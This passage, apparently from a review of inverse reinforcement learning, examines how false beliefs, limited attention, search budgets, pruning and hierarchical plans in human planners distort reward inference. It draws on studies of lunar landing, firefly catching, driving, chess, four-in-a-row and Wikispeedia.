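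The assistance program used this inferred belief without being told the landing site. Each time the player pressed a key, the program calculated where the player expected the craft to go next under the slower physics. It then took the action that would come closest to that result under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

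The assistance worked even though each person's assistant was trained only on the unassisted games of earlier participants. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own games, the model came out the same. This suggests that players shared an error, but it also means that the study provides little evidence about how people's beliefs differ.

The experiment improved landings, but that does not show that the model predicts players' actions well. Reddy and colleagues say that the learned physics explain the players' actions better than the real physics do, but they report no held-out likelihood for the players. They also did not infer an unknown reward from human play, so the only evidence that a belief model corrects the inferred reward comes from the simulated users.

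The better landings have other possible explanations too. Assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a program that only slowed the craft might also have prevented crashes, but the study did not include that comparison. Slow reactions could also look like a false belief, because a player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts half a second late will fire the engine too late. The model has no reaction delay, so it can account for late firing only through the believed physics or through noise.

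### Catching fireflies

The lander's position was always visible on the screen, but in many tasks people have to work out where they are as they move, so the planner must also represent their beliefs about the current state. Inverse rational control does this by assuming that a person acts optimally given their own rewards and costs and an internal model of the task, which may be wrong. Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow developed a version for continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020).

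Kwon and colleagues tested their method on a task in which a target, called a firefly, blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual world. The agent controls its forward and turning speeds, and earns a reward if it stops close enough to the now invisible target. The ground's texture shows how fast the agent is moving, but there are no landmarks, so the agent must keep updating its estimate of its own position. They showed that the method recovered the known internal parameters of simulated agents.

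*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) later fitted the method to people. It compared 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical participants, who used a joystick to steer towards fireflies. The internal model had parameters for how strongly the joystick moves the person, how noisy that movement is, how noisy vision is, how uncertain the first glimpse of the target is, and how large the penalty is for moving the joystick. Each parameter had one value for forward movement and one for turning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find good policies for the whole family of internal models, then looked for the model that best matched each person's paths.

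Autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted models, they underestimated how fast they were turning and had lower action costs. Someone who underestimates their turning will hold the joystick over too long, which would exaggerate the curve. A modeller who assumed accurate beliefs would have to attribute the curve to noise or to preferences, such as a low cost of turning.

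The data constrain combinations of parameters better than they constrain any single one. For example, a person might hold the joystick over because they think it turns them slowly, because they find holding it easy, or both. Chen and colleagues found that group differences in each parameter were small compared with its uncertainty, and the groups separated better only when the parameters were considered jointly. This separation is weak evidence by itself, since a classifier using this many parameters will separate 39 people to some extent even if their labels are random. Chen and colleagues state that the fitted models reproduced the participants' behaviour, but give no score on held-out trials.

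In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) had earlier fitted the same kind of model to monkeys. When the controls behaved unexpectedly, the monkeys changed how much they relied on what they saw. The fitted rewards also implied that the monkeys valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. This preference is hard to distinguish from the effects of beliefs and effort, because a monkey that expected to lose its way while turning, or found turning tiring, would also try less hard to reach targets to the side.

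### Changing how the joystick works

A more direct test is to change the true dynamics and check whether people's beliefs change to match. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) varied the joystick's dynamics between trials. The joystick ranged from responding quickly and in effect setting the person's velocity, as in normal driving, to responding slowly and in effect setting their acceleration, as on ice. Its time constant, which measures how sluggish it was, ranged from roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds. Participants saw the ground move, felt their seat move in the dark, or had both cues, and they received no feedback on where they had stopped.

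People travelled further when the controls were more sluggish, although the target's distance gave them no reason to. The correlation between the controls' time constant and the error in distance was 0.52 when people could only feel the movement and 0.36 when they could only see it. A modeller who assumed people understood the joystick would infer that they wanted to stop further away on sluggish trials.

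Stavropoulos and colleagues instead suppose that each person starts with a prior belief about the time constant and combines it with evidence from the current trial. The estimate is a weighted average of the two on a logarithmic scale. The fitted parameters imply that the true value gets a weight of about 8% when people only felt the movement and 51% when they only saw it. If the true time constant is 3 seconds and the prior is centred on 1.8 seconds, the average across trials, people would estimate 1.9 seconds from feeling alone and 2.3 seconds from sight alone.

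The researchers replayed each person's joystick movements with the estimated time constant to reconstruct where the person believed they had stopped. The errors in these believed stopping places no longer correlated with the true time constant. On this account, people aimed consistently at the same place but were wrong about where the joystick had taken them.

Stavropoulos and colleagues chose each person's parameters to make the believed errors as small as possible, which partly guarantees that result. But none of the rival models fully reproduced it. A model that assumed one fixed time constant for all trials did about as well when people only felt the movement, but it reversed the correlation when they could see. Carrying over the estimate from the last trial with visual cues didn't remove the correlation. A rule that switched the controls at a set distance from the target, with no belief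 about the dynamics, predicted a much stronger effect of the joystick than people showed. These comparisons are good evidence for a false belief, although they don't test predictions of new choices.

On average, people stopped at 88% of the target's distance with vision and at 76% without it. The model assumes this general shortfall, and the false belief explains only how it varies with the joystick. Stavropoulos and colleagues attribute differences between the senses to growing uncertainty about position, so a modeller who treated all stopping short as a dislike of effort would still misjudge the reward.

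### Costs and beliefs in a tracking task

Beliefs about the dynamics can be compared with other sources of error by adding them one at a time. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, do this for a task in which people follow a randomly moving target with a computer mouse. They fit four models, each of which includes the previous one as a special case:

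1. An ideal observer estimates the target's position from noisy vision and takes no actions.
2. An optimal actor moves the cursor towards the estimated position, with some motor noise.
3. A bounded actor also pays a cost for large movements, and so may let the cursor lag behind.
4. A subjective actor may also hold false beliefs about how the target moves.

For example, a subjective actor may believe that the target keeps its velocity from one moment to the next, when it really takes independent random steps. The actor will then overshoot the target and have to move back.

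Leaving out one source of error distorts the estimates of the others. In simulations, models without motor noise and movement costs made people's eyesight seem worse than it was, because poor vision was the only factor in the models that could explain a lagging cursor. The reward shift has the same cause, but in these simulations the omission distorted the estimate of perceptual uncertainty instead of the reward.

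Straub and Rothkopf also fitted the models to human data from three published experiments. They compared the models using the widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict similar new data from its fit to existing data, with a penalty for flexibility. They report overwhelming evidence against the models that included only perception. The comparison covers motor noise, movement costs and false beliefs together, so it doesn't show how much false beliefs alone contribute.

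All these studies represent a false belief as incorrect dynamics or a poor prior. People may also process new evidence badly. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, allow for this by dividing the planner into a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. Either can be biased. For example, a driver with an accurate map might still underreact to a "road closed" sign. A model in which the driver always updates correctly could explain this only if the driver had doubted the sign from the start.

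### Planning with some things left out

Reddy and colleagues mention that people may also act on the wrong dynamics because they know the real ones but find them too complicated to plan with, and so use a simplified version. Ho and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea as value-guided construal and studied it in people planning routes through mazes. A construal is a simplified picture of a task that includes only some of its objects.

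Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, explain the model with a driver overtaking on a motorway. The driver needs to consider the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but not the one parked at the roadside. Including the parked car would take more effort and wouldn't change the plan. The value of a construal $C$ is therefore

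$$\text{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the best policy for a world that contains only the objects in $C$, $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward that policy gets in the full world, and $|C|$ is the number of objects included. Leaving out the car in the passing lane would save one unit of effort but risk a crash.

Calculating this value requires knowing how each simplified plan would turn out in the full world, including the objects left out, so the formula is better read as describing which simplifications are worthwhile than as a procedure people follow. According to Banerjee and colleagues, later work showed that learned biases and how people direct their visual attention also influence which construals they form. The human studies used simple, discrete tasks to allow tight experimental control.

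Banerjee and colleagues add such biases to the formula and try to infer them from behaviour. A person picks a construal with probability

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(s,C)}$$

where $\phi_i$ counts the objects of type $i$ in the construal. A positive weight $\lambda_i$ makes the person more likely to notice that type of object, and a negative one makes them more likely to overlook it.

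### Driving over ice

The main example is a small grid on which a car receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On an ice patch, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with unlimited attention avoids both ice patches on the route. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

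A simplified version shows why. Suppose the first patch lies between cones and the second between parked cars, and the driver notices the cones and cars in any case. A detour around either patch lowers the reward by 2. Crossing the first patch lowers it by 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so noticing that patch saves 2. Hitting a parked car lowers the reward by 200, counting the lost goal, so crossing the second patch lowers it by 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average, and noticing that patch saves 78. Noticing either patch takes one unit of effort.

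| Weight on noticing ice | Net value of noticing the first patch | Net value of noticing the second patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77 |
| −10 | −9 | 67 |
| −100 | −99 | −23 |

Drivers who overlook ice can look as though they like it. If their turns are also Boltzmann-noisy with $\beta = 1$, drivers who don't notice the first patch will cross it 88% of the time, because crossing saves a detour of 2. A modeller who assumes full attention will infer a bonus of 4 for driving on ice, which equals the expected damage the drivers overlooked.

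A harmless ice patch one lane away would expose the modeller's error in inferring that the driver gets a bonus for driving on ice. If swerving onto the patch carries a penalty of 2, the modeller predicts that the driver will do so 88% of the time to collect the bonus. A driver who doesn't notice ice would drive over it 12% of the time.

### Which attentional biases can be recovered

To infer the weights, Banerjee and colleagues add up the probability of a recorded drive $\zeta$ over all the construals the driver might have had:

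$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

They then search for the weights that maximise it. The driver picks a construal at the start of the drive and keeps it to the end. The true reward is known throughout.

They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but had more difficulty with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to any in their way whatever their bias. This kind of bias is therefore hardest to measure for the most dangerous objects. In the simplified example, noticing a parked car directly ahead avoids a loss of nearly 200, so weights of −50 and 50 would lead to the same behaviour.

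Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by changing the reward. They simulated 100 drives by someone with a moderate tendency to overlook ice, then fitted a model with full attention to those drives. The fit could include a bonus for ice and another for ice between cones, and could adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal.

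The failure makes sense, because a driver who doesn't notice the ice sees no difference in danger between the patches. A fully attentive driver who likes ice still has to weigh the bonus for crossing it against the possible consequences of a slip, which can vary from patch to patch. The model then has to treat the crossings that the bonus can't explain as noise.

Some other reward could still match the driver's choices, because the researchers looked for a scenario that would show the problem and let the reward change only through two bonuses. A reward set separately for every action in every state could reproduce the share of drivers making each turn, even with the wrong dynamics. But someone who overlooks ice does so for the whole trip, so a driver who crosses one patch is more likely to cross the next. A Boltzmann policy can't represent this pattern, just as it can't represent a commuter's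 habit.

A second set of simulations used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded vehicle movements. To keep the calculation manageable, Banerjee and colleagues let each simulated driver attend to only one other vehicle. The biases concerned how far that vehicle was from the driver's line of travel, the direction it was heading and whether it was approaching. The method reliably recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, split into 80 short drives.

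A pre-trained artificial driver produced all the behaviour used for inference in these scenes, because the dataset records vehicles' positions but not the drivers' actions. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded human paths, but no human driver's biases were estimated. The simulated drivers also chose construals by the same formula that the method then fitted, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. With real drivers, the modeller wouldn't know the reward, and might not be able to tell whether someone who cut in closely hadn't noticed the other car or was in a hurry.

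## Limited search in games and planning tasks

One kind of resource-bounded planner has a search budget, which limits how many steps, positions or routes it can examine before it has to choose. A driver with such a limit may notice everything on the map and still stop comparing routes too early. This differs from overlooking an ice patch, which leaves the ice out of the plan.

### Errors where the search is hard

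A Boltzmann planner's error rate depends only on how far apart the options' true values are. When a person stops searching early, errors happen because they haven't found the better option yet, so errors should become more common when that option is harder to find, even if its value stays the same.

Suppose someone at a fork can walk two steps left to a café, worth 3 to them, or four steps right to a park, worth 4. They search the map in their head one step at a time in every direction, and treat a path as worth 0 until they find something on it. In an open maze with a single corridor on each side, they find the park after examining 6 positions. In a branching maze where every position has two exits, they may need to examine up to 30. The table shows how often they walk towards the park, with Boltzmann noise of $\beta = 1$ in the final choice.

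| Planner | Open maze | Branching maze |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise on the true values | 73% | 73% |
| Search stops after 10 positions | 73% | 5% |
| Search stops after 10 or 40 positions, equally often | 73% | 39% |

A modeller who assumes a full search and knows what the café is worth can infer the park's value from these choices. If the person always stops after 10 positions, the modeller infers the correct value of 4 from the open maze but 0 from the branching one. No single value fits both mazes. Letting $\beta$ differ between mazes doesn't help, because even with $\beta$ at zero, the model predicts that the person heads towards the park half of the time.

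*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) makes the same argument with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the blue star when the orange one becomes harder to find, even though the best path to the orange star has not become longer.

### Summing over search budgets

The latent inference budget model treats the budget $n$ as unknown and sums over the values it might take:

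$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_n p_i(n)\, P(a \mid s;\, r, n)$$

Here $P(a \mid s; r, n)$ is the probability of action $a$ for a planner with reward $r$ that stops after $n$ steps of search. The weight $p_i(n)$ is the probability that person or group $i$ has a budget of $n$ steps on a given choice. All groups share one reward and differ only in their budgets. The modeller seeks the reward and weights that make the recorded actions most probable. SC-AIRL, the pedestrian and highway model, similarly mixes planning depths.

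In the branching maze, the person whose budget is equally likely to be 10 or 40 walks towards the park 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 73% = 39% of the time. Someone who searches the whole maze and values the park at 2.55 would do so equally often, so the modeller couldn't tell the two apart from that maze alone. The open maze distinguishes them, because there the person with the varying budget would walk towards the park 73% of the time and the full searcher only 39%.

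Computing the sum requires the planner's choice at every possible budget. Many search methods are anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. Each stage builds on the one before, so a single long run also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets. One run of 20 steps gives the same 20 answers as separate searches for each budget from 1 to 20, which would take 210 steps in total.

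Jacob and colleagues define an anytime algorithm as one in which each stage takes a constant amount of time. Exploring a branching maze level by level doesn't strictly meet this definition, since each level contains more positions than the last, but the modeller still only has to run the search for the largest budget.

### Simulated agents in a maze

The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, where exit $i$ had a reward $R_i$. An agent with a budget of $n$ considered every path of $n$ steps and estimated the value of the position at the end of each one. The best estimate among the paths that began with an action became the value of that action, and the agent then chose with Boltzmann noise. The estimate was a weighted average of the exits' rewards, with $d_i$ the distance to exit $i$ ignoring walls:

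$$V(s) = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, e^{-d_i R_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i R_i}}$$

The weights fall with distance, and they fall faster for exits with higher rewards. If a position is two steps from an exit worth 1 and two steps from another worth 3, the estimate is only 1.04. An agent therefore has to search most of the way to a good exit before it recognises the exit's value, so a small budget strongly affects where it goes.

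Five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The latent budget model recovered these budgets almost perfectly and matched 44% of held-out actions. A Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$ matched 20%, and its $\beta$ did not differ significantly between the agents. A model with the budget fixed at 0 steps matched 5%, and one with the budget fixed at 20 steps matched 16%.

The lead of 24 percentage points is by far the largest in the paper, but the simulated agents followed exactly the planner that the latent budget model assumes. The competing models were also weak, since random guessing among the four directions would match 25% of actions. Jacob and colleagues checked the recovered budgets but did not report how close the inferred exit rewards were to the true ones. They suggest that errors in those rewards explain all of the model's remaining wrong predictions. But some wrong predictions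 were unavoidable because the agents chose with random noise.

### Describing colours

The second test used human data from a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. Monroe and colleagues (2017) had recorded 46,994 rounds from 948 of these games.

The planner here is Rational Speech Acts, a model of language. It starts with a listener who takes words literally. A speaker picks words in proportion to the chance that this listener will choose the right colour. A more sophisticated listener then infers which colour would have led the speaker to use those words. The search budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning, much like the levels in level-k models of games.

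Suppose two of the colours are a plain purple and a bluish purple. A literal listener who hears "purple" picks either with equal probability, and one who hears "blue" picks the bluish purple 80% of the time. A speaker describing the bluish purple then says "blue" 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time, and a speaker describing the plain purple says "purple" 71% of the time. A listener who takes this into account understands "purple" to mean the plain one 65% of the time instead of 50%.

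Jacob and colleagues predicted the target colour from the speaker's description and, in a further test, the colour the listener picked. They fitted separate budget weights for either six groups of players, ranked by win rate, or three levels of difficulty, based on how similar the colours were. The rival model always used one round of reasoning and had a fitted distribution of $\beta$. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

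| Prediction and grouping | Literal listener | One round | Fitted β | Latent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's target, by skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Speaker's target, by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Listener's choice, by skill | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Listener's choice, by difficulty | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 82.1 |

The latent budget model did slightly better than the fitted $\beta$ when the groups reflected skill, and slightly worse when they reflected difficulty. The test set contained about 4,700 rounds, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points is about five rounds. The literal listener, which does no reasoning about the speaker, already identified 83.3% of the targets, leaving little for a search budget to explain.

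The inferred budgets suggested that the weakest players' descriptions were entirely literal, while stronger players mixed literal and strategic ones. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty, the model inferred strategic descriptions only for the hardest rounds. The fitted values of $\beta$ showed no such clear pattern. These games don't test the inference of an unknown reward, because both players want the listener to pick the target.

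### Chess moves

For chess, the planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search budget is the number of positions it adds. At each point in the tree, it explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the current estimate of the move's value, $\pi_0(a)$ is how likely a typical player is to make it, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it and $N$ is the total number of tries. The exploration constant $c$ controls how closely the search sticks to typical moves. Suppose a typical move has a value of 0.5 and a $\pi_0$ of 0.6, a rarer move has a value of 0.6 and a $\pi_0$ of 0.1, and the search has tried each eight times. With $c = 1$ it looks at the typical move next, and with $c = 0.3$ it looks at the rarer one.

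Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from the chess website Lichess to supply both the typical moves and the value estimates. They kept the network fixed and fitted the budget weights to another 50,000 moves by players in three bands of Elo rating, which measures playing strength. The rival model varied the exploration constant $c$ instead of the budget, so this test did not compare limited search with a Boltzmann $\beta$. The network alone matched 42.06% of the players' moves, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 positions matched 43.64%.

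| Groups with separate weights | Fitted exploration constant | Latent budget |
|---|---|---|
| Player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

Adding search improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and fitting the search budget added about another 0.5. The network alone is a form of behaviour cloning, which beat every reward-based model in the pedestrian and highway tasks. In chess, the search builds on the cloned policy, and the combination was more accurate than the policy alone.

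With players grouped by rating, the latent budget model correctly predicts about 48 more of the 12,040 test moves than the other model, a lead of 0.4 percentage points. This lead exceeds two standard errors only if there were fewer than about 580 moves that just one of the two models predicted correctly, and Jacob and colleagues don't report that number. They also don't report likelihoods for chess. The latent budget model leads in all three groupings, but these use the same moves, so they aren't independent tests.

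The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which ranged from under half a minute to 25 minutes or more per game. This would be expected if the budget measures how much people think. But the budgets could also rise with the player's rating because a strong player may see at a glance what the network finds only after examining 100 positions. The inferred budget would then be large even if the player searched very little.

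These results also can't show a reward shift, because the network's value estimates were already fixed when Jacob and colleagues fitted the budgets, and every model used the same estimates.

### A model of four-in-a-row

A modeller can separate better search from better judgment only by fitting both for each player. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) does this for a two-player game on a 4-by-9 board. Players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple to learn but has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

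Their model estimates how good a position is for a player by counting patterns on the board:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[f_i(s, \text{own}) - f_i(s, \text{opponent})\big]$$

The features $f_i$ are closeness to the centre, two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The weights $w_i$ differ from person to person, and another parameter lets patterns count differently depending on whose turn it is. To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

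1. With a small probability, play at random and skip the other steps.
2. Randomly overlook some of the patterns for the whole of this move.
3. Follow the line of play that currently looks best for both sides to its end, and consider every legal move from there.
4. Evaluate each resulting position with some random noise, and discard any move that falls short of the best one by more than a threshold. This is called pruning.
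5. Update the values of the earlier positions, assuming that each side picks its own best move.
6. Stop with a fixed probability, or return to step 3. After stopping, play the move with the highest value.

In an example from the paper, the first two candidate moves have values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds a reply that lowers its value to 0.3, so the search turns to the second. Pruning saves effort, but it can discard a winning move if the player has overlooked the pattern that makes it a win.

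Forty people played against each other without a time limit and made about 137 moves each. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters to each person separately, using fivefold cross-validation to test predictions on moves left out of the fit. The model matched 40.8% of these moves, while a random choice among 20 empty squares would match 5%.

They also tested the model on new tasks. After fitting it to games that another 40 people played against a computer, they used it to predict which of two given moves each person would prefer. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, in positions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Its predictions of how people would rate their chances of winning correlated with the actual ratings at 0.38. Both results were better than chance, so the model's fit didn't come only from habits in choosing squares.

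### Removing parts of the model

*Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (2021), a preprint of the same study by van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, describes how the held-out likelihood changed when they removed or replaced parts of the model.

| Change to the model | Held-out likelihood |
|---|---|
| Remove any one board feature | Considerably worse |
| Remove tree search, so that the player looks only one move ahead | Considerably worse |
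| Remove the overlooking of patterns | Considerably worse |
| Remove pruning, or the noise in evaluations | Worse |
| Count patterns equally whoever's turn it is | Slightly worse |
| Replace each person's weights with the ones that best track the true outcome | Poor |
| Use Monte Carlo tree search | Poor |
| Search every branch to a fixed depth, or stop after a fixed number of rounds | Almost the same |

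There is good evidence that these players searched ahead and overlooked things. It is hard to tell from their moves how they decided where to look or when to stop, because a person who examines every branch to the same depth makes much the same moves as one who follows the most promising line.

The poor result for Monte Carlo tree search in four-in-a-row is compatible with the chess study, because the two algorithms evaluate positions differently. The four-in-a-row version plays the game out with a simulated player that looks one move ahead, while the chess version uses a network trained on human games.

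Predictions were poor when each person's weights were replaced with the best ones, so people's evaluations were not simply noisy versions of the correct ones. The weights aren't a reward in the usual sense, since a player who gives three in a row a high weight wants to win and sees the pattern as a sign of winning. But the same concern applies, because a wrong assumption about how far people search could change the inferred weights.

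Van Opheusden and colleagues tested whether their model's parameters could be confused with one another by fixing one at a time and checking whether the others shifted to compensate. They conclude that planning depth and the feature weights are not easily confused, at least for the features in the model. Fitting the model to large amounts of simulated data would have been a more direct test, but it took too much computing time, so they did not rely on it.

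Eye movements support the idea that players overlook patterns. In a separate experiment, ten people played while a camera tracked their gaze. Van Opheusden and colleagues picked out positions where the player's move made little sense unless the player had missed something. In most of these positions, the player had never looked at the square that the model without overlooking would have chosen.

The 22 alternative models did not include behaviour cloning, so the study doesn't show how much of people's play a search model leaves unexplained.

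### How far ahead players look

Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's tree when the search stops. Over five sessions, the estimated depth of 30 players grew by about one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained 90 Elo points on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, with a small loss from slightly worse feature weights. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from thinking for longer.

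The same increase in depth appeared in a random sample of 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app. In that group, the feature weights improved as well. The app's users started with worse weights than the laboratory players, so they had more room to improve.

To test whether the measure responds to thinking time, 30 other people were limited to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose by about 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits (p = 0.019), but people did not play better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further.

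The model's estimates of changes in planning depth are more trustworthy than its estimates of absolute depth. It puts most people at four to six moves ahead, which is further than players report or earlier studies found. One reason is that the model ends its search at random, often after its decision has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimates fell. Researchers can't determine from choices alone how strict that rule should be. In the preprint, the estimates for the time-limit experiment were about one move lower than in the published version, although they rose with thinking time at the same rate.

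### Pruning and the inferred reward

The pruning step is based on work by Huys and colleagues (2012), who had people make a series of choices that they could plan as a decision tree. As van Opheusden and colleagues summarise it, people planned along several branches and dropped the unpromising ones.

Pruning, in which a person is more likely to stop exploring a path after a bad step, differs from a general limit on depth. Suppose a person instead stops with the same probability $g$ after every step and counts whatever lies beyond as 0. The average weight on a reward $k$ steps away is then $(1-g)^k$, the same as exponential discounting with a factor of $1-g$. With pruning, the weight on a later reward also depends on what comes before it. No discount function can reproduce this, because a discount function depends only on time.

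An invented example shows how pruning affects the inferred reward. One path loses 6 at the first step and then gains 10, for a total of 4, and another path is worth 2. With $\beta = 1$, a person who always plans beyond the loss takes the first path 88% of the time. A person who stops considering that path at the loss half the time takes it 44% of the time. A modeller who assumes no pruning will infer a later gain of 7.8 instead of 10.

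Swapping the order of the two steps exposes the error. If the gain of 10 comes before the loss of 6, no early loss deters the person and they take the path 88% of the time, but the modeller who inferred a gain of 7.8 still predicts 44%.

### The cost of looking ahead

People may also choose their own search budget by stopping when more planning is no longer worth the effort. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) estimates how much effort people are avoiding. The method uses a task called Mouselab-MDP, in which people click on locations to reveal hidden rewards before choosing a route. The clicks record which parts of the future a person considered.

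Suppose a hidden reward is equally likely to be 10 or −10, and the person can take a sure 0 instead. Uncovering the reward before choosing is worth 5 on average, because the person can take it if it is 10 and take the 0 otherwise. If each step into the future subtracts $c$ from this value, uncovering a reward three steps away has a net value of $5 - 3c$. With $\beta = 1$, if a person uncovers that reward 27% of the time, the net value of uncovering it must be −1, so $c$ is 2. The same person would uncover a reward one step away 95% of the time.

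This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to thinking. The modeller knows the rewards on the route and uses the clicks to infer how much effort planning takes. Without clicks, as in ordinary data, this effort is easy to confuse with the rewards themselves, because a person who doesn't look at a distant reward behaves as if it had no value. Felso, Jain and Lieder suggest in *Measuring the costs of planning* that present bias might partly reflect the growing effort of looking further ahead. An experimenter could test this by showing the distant rewards without requiring clicks. People who had only been avoiding the effort would then take those rewards into account, while people who discount the future would still give them little weight.

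Felso found that a model with several planning costs, including one for depth, explained people's planning better than simpler models did. However, data simulated from the best model resembled human behaviour no more closely than data from the other models. In an experiment that varied how costly planning was, the method reliably recovered individual differences in the depth cost for about 70% of people.

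The inferred costs did not predict people's answers to questionnaires about planning habits, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms, although exploratory analyses found some small correlations. This may be because the cost of planning in a short computer task has little to do with planning in daily life. But Felso developed the method partly because self-reports of planning may be inaccurate, which could also explain the result.

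### Plans built from familiar routes

People can also reduce the work of planning by reusing plans they already know. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models a person who chooses between single actions and ready-made sequences of actions, called options. For example, a driver might treat "go to work" as one option instead of planning each turn. The person chooses among options with Boltzmann noise.

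A person who plans with options, which are sequences of actions chosen as a unit, makes fewer separate decisions and so fewer errors. Someone who faces five two-way choices and gets each right 73% of the time will follow the best path 21% of the time. If they know the whole path as one option and have a single alternative worth one unit less, they will follow it 73% of the time.

Options can also lead to detours. A driver who knows the way to work may reach a nearby shop by driving to work and then turning back. A modeller who assumes the driver plans every turn might conclude that the driver enjoys the extra stretch of road.

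The modeller sees only the turns, and has to consider every sequence of options that could have produced them. The probability of a recorded path $\tau$ is the sum over these sequences $\omega$:

$$P(\tau) = \sum_{\omega} P(\tau \mid \omega)\, P(\omega)$$

The method is hard to apply to large problems because the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the number of places that options lead to.

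Cundy and Filan first tested the hierarchical model on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. Every move carried a penalty of 1, except for moves into up to five unknown squares, and the task was to infer which squares had no penalty. The driver had options that led to squares near the usual pick-up points. From five trips, the hierarchical model assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, even though it also had to infer the driver's options. The standard model assigned it less than 0.03. With more trips, that probability fell further, because the standard model treated each detour as evidence against the true reward.

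The human data come from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking as few links as possible. Cundy and Filan used thousands of games, excluding those in which the player clicked the "back" button. They set the reward in advance at −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target, so the only unknown was the target article. The game assigns each player a target, so they could check whether the inferred target was correct.

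They gave the modelled player options for navigating to the articles that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". The model fitted best with about 150 of these options, a $\beta$ of 0.4 for choosing among links and options, and a $\beta$ of 3, which makes choices less noisy, for carrying out an option. Adding options halved the negative log-likelihood on the training games.

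On the other half of the games, each model had to choose between the true target and a random article the same number of clicks from the player's current page. The standard model was right 62% of the time on average and the hierarchical model 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was about as good as an earlier method based on text similarity between articles, but worse than one with hand-crafted features.

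The gain of four percentage points is better evidence for hierarchical planning than the halved loss. Players often click on popular articles, so any model that makes those clicks more likely will have a lower loss, whether or not players plan in stages. But a general preference for popular articles would make those clicks more likely for every target, so it would largely cancel out when the model compares two possible targets.

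This directly tests how a planner assumption affects inference from human behaviour, but only for one part of the reward. The model did not have to infer how much players disliked each extra click or how much they cared about winning. It also gave every player the same 150 options, so it could not represent one player navigating by geography and another by biology.

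## Misjudged risk and limited reasoning about other people

A planner can examine every outcome and still weigh them badly. People may treat a 5% chance as if it were larger, or mind losing $10 more than they enjoy winning it. In a game against another person, the chance of each outcome also depends on what that person does, which the player has to guess.

### Distorted outcomes and probabilities

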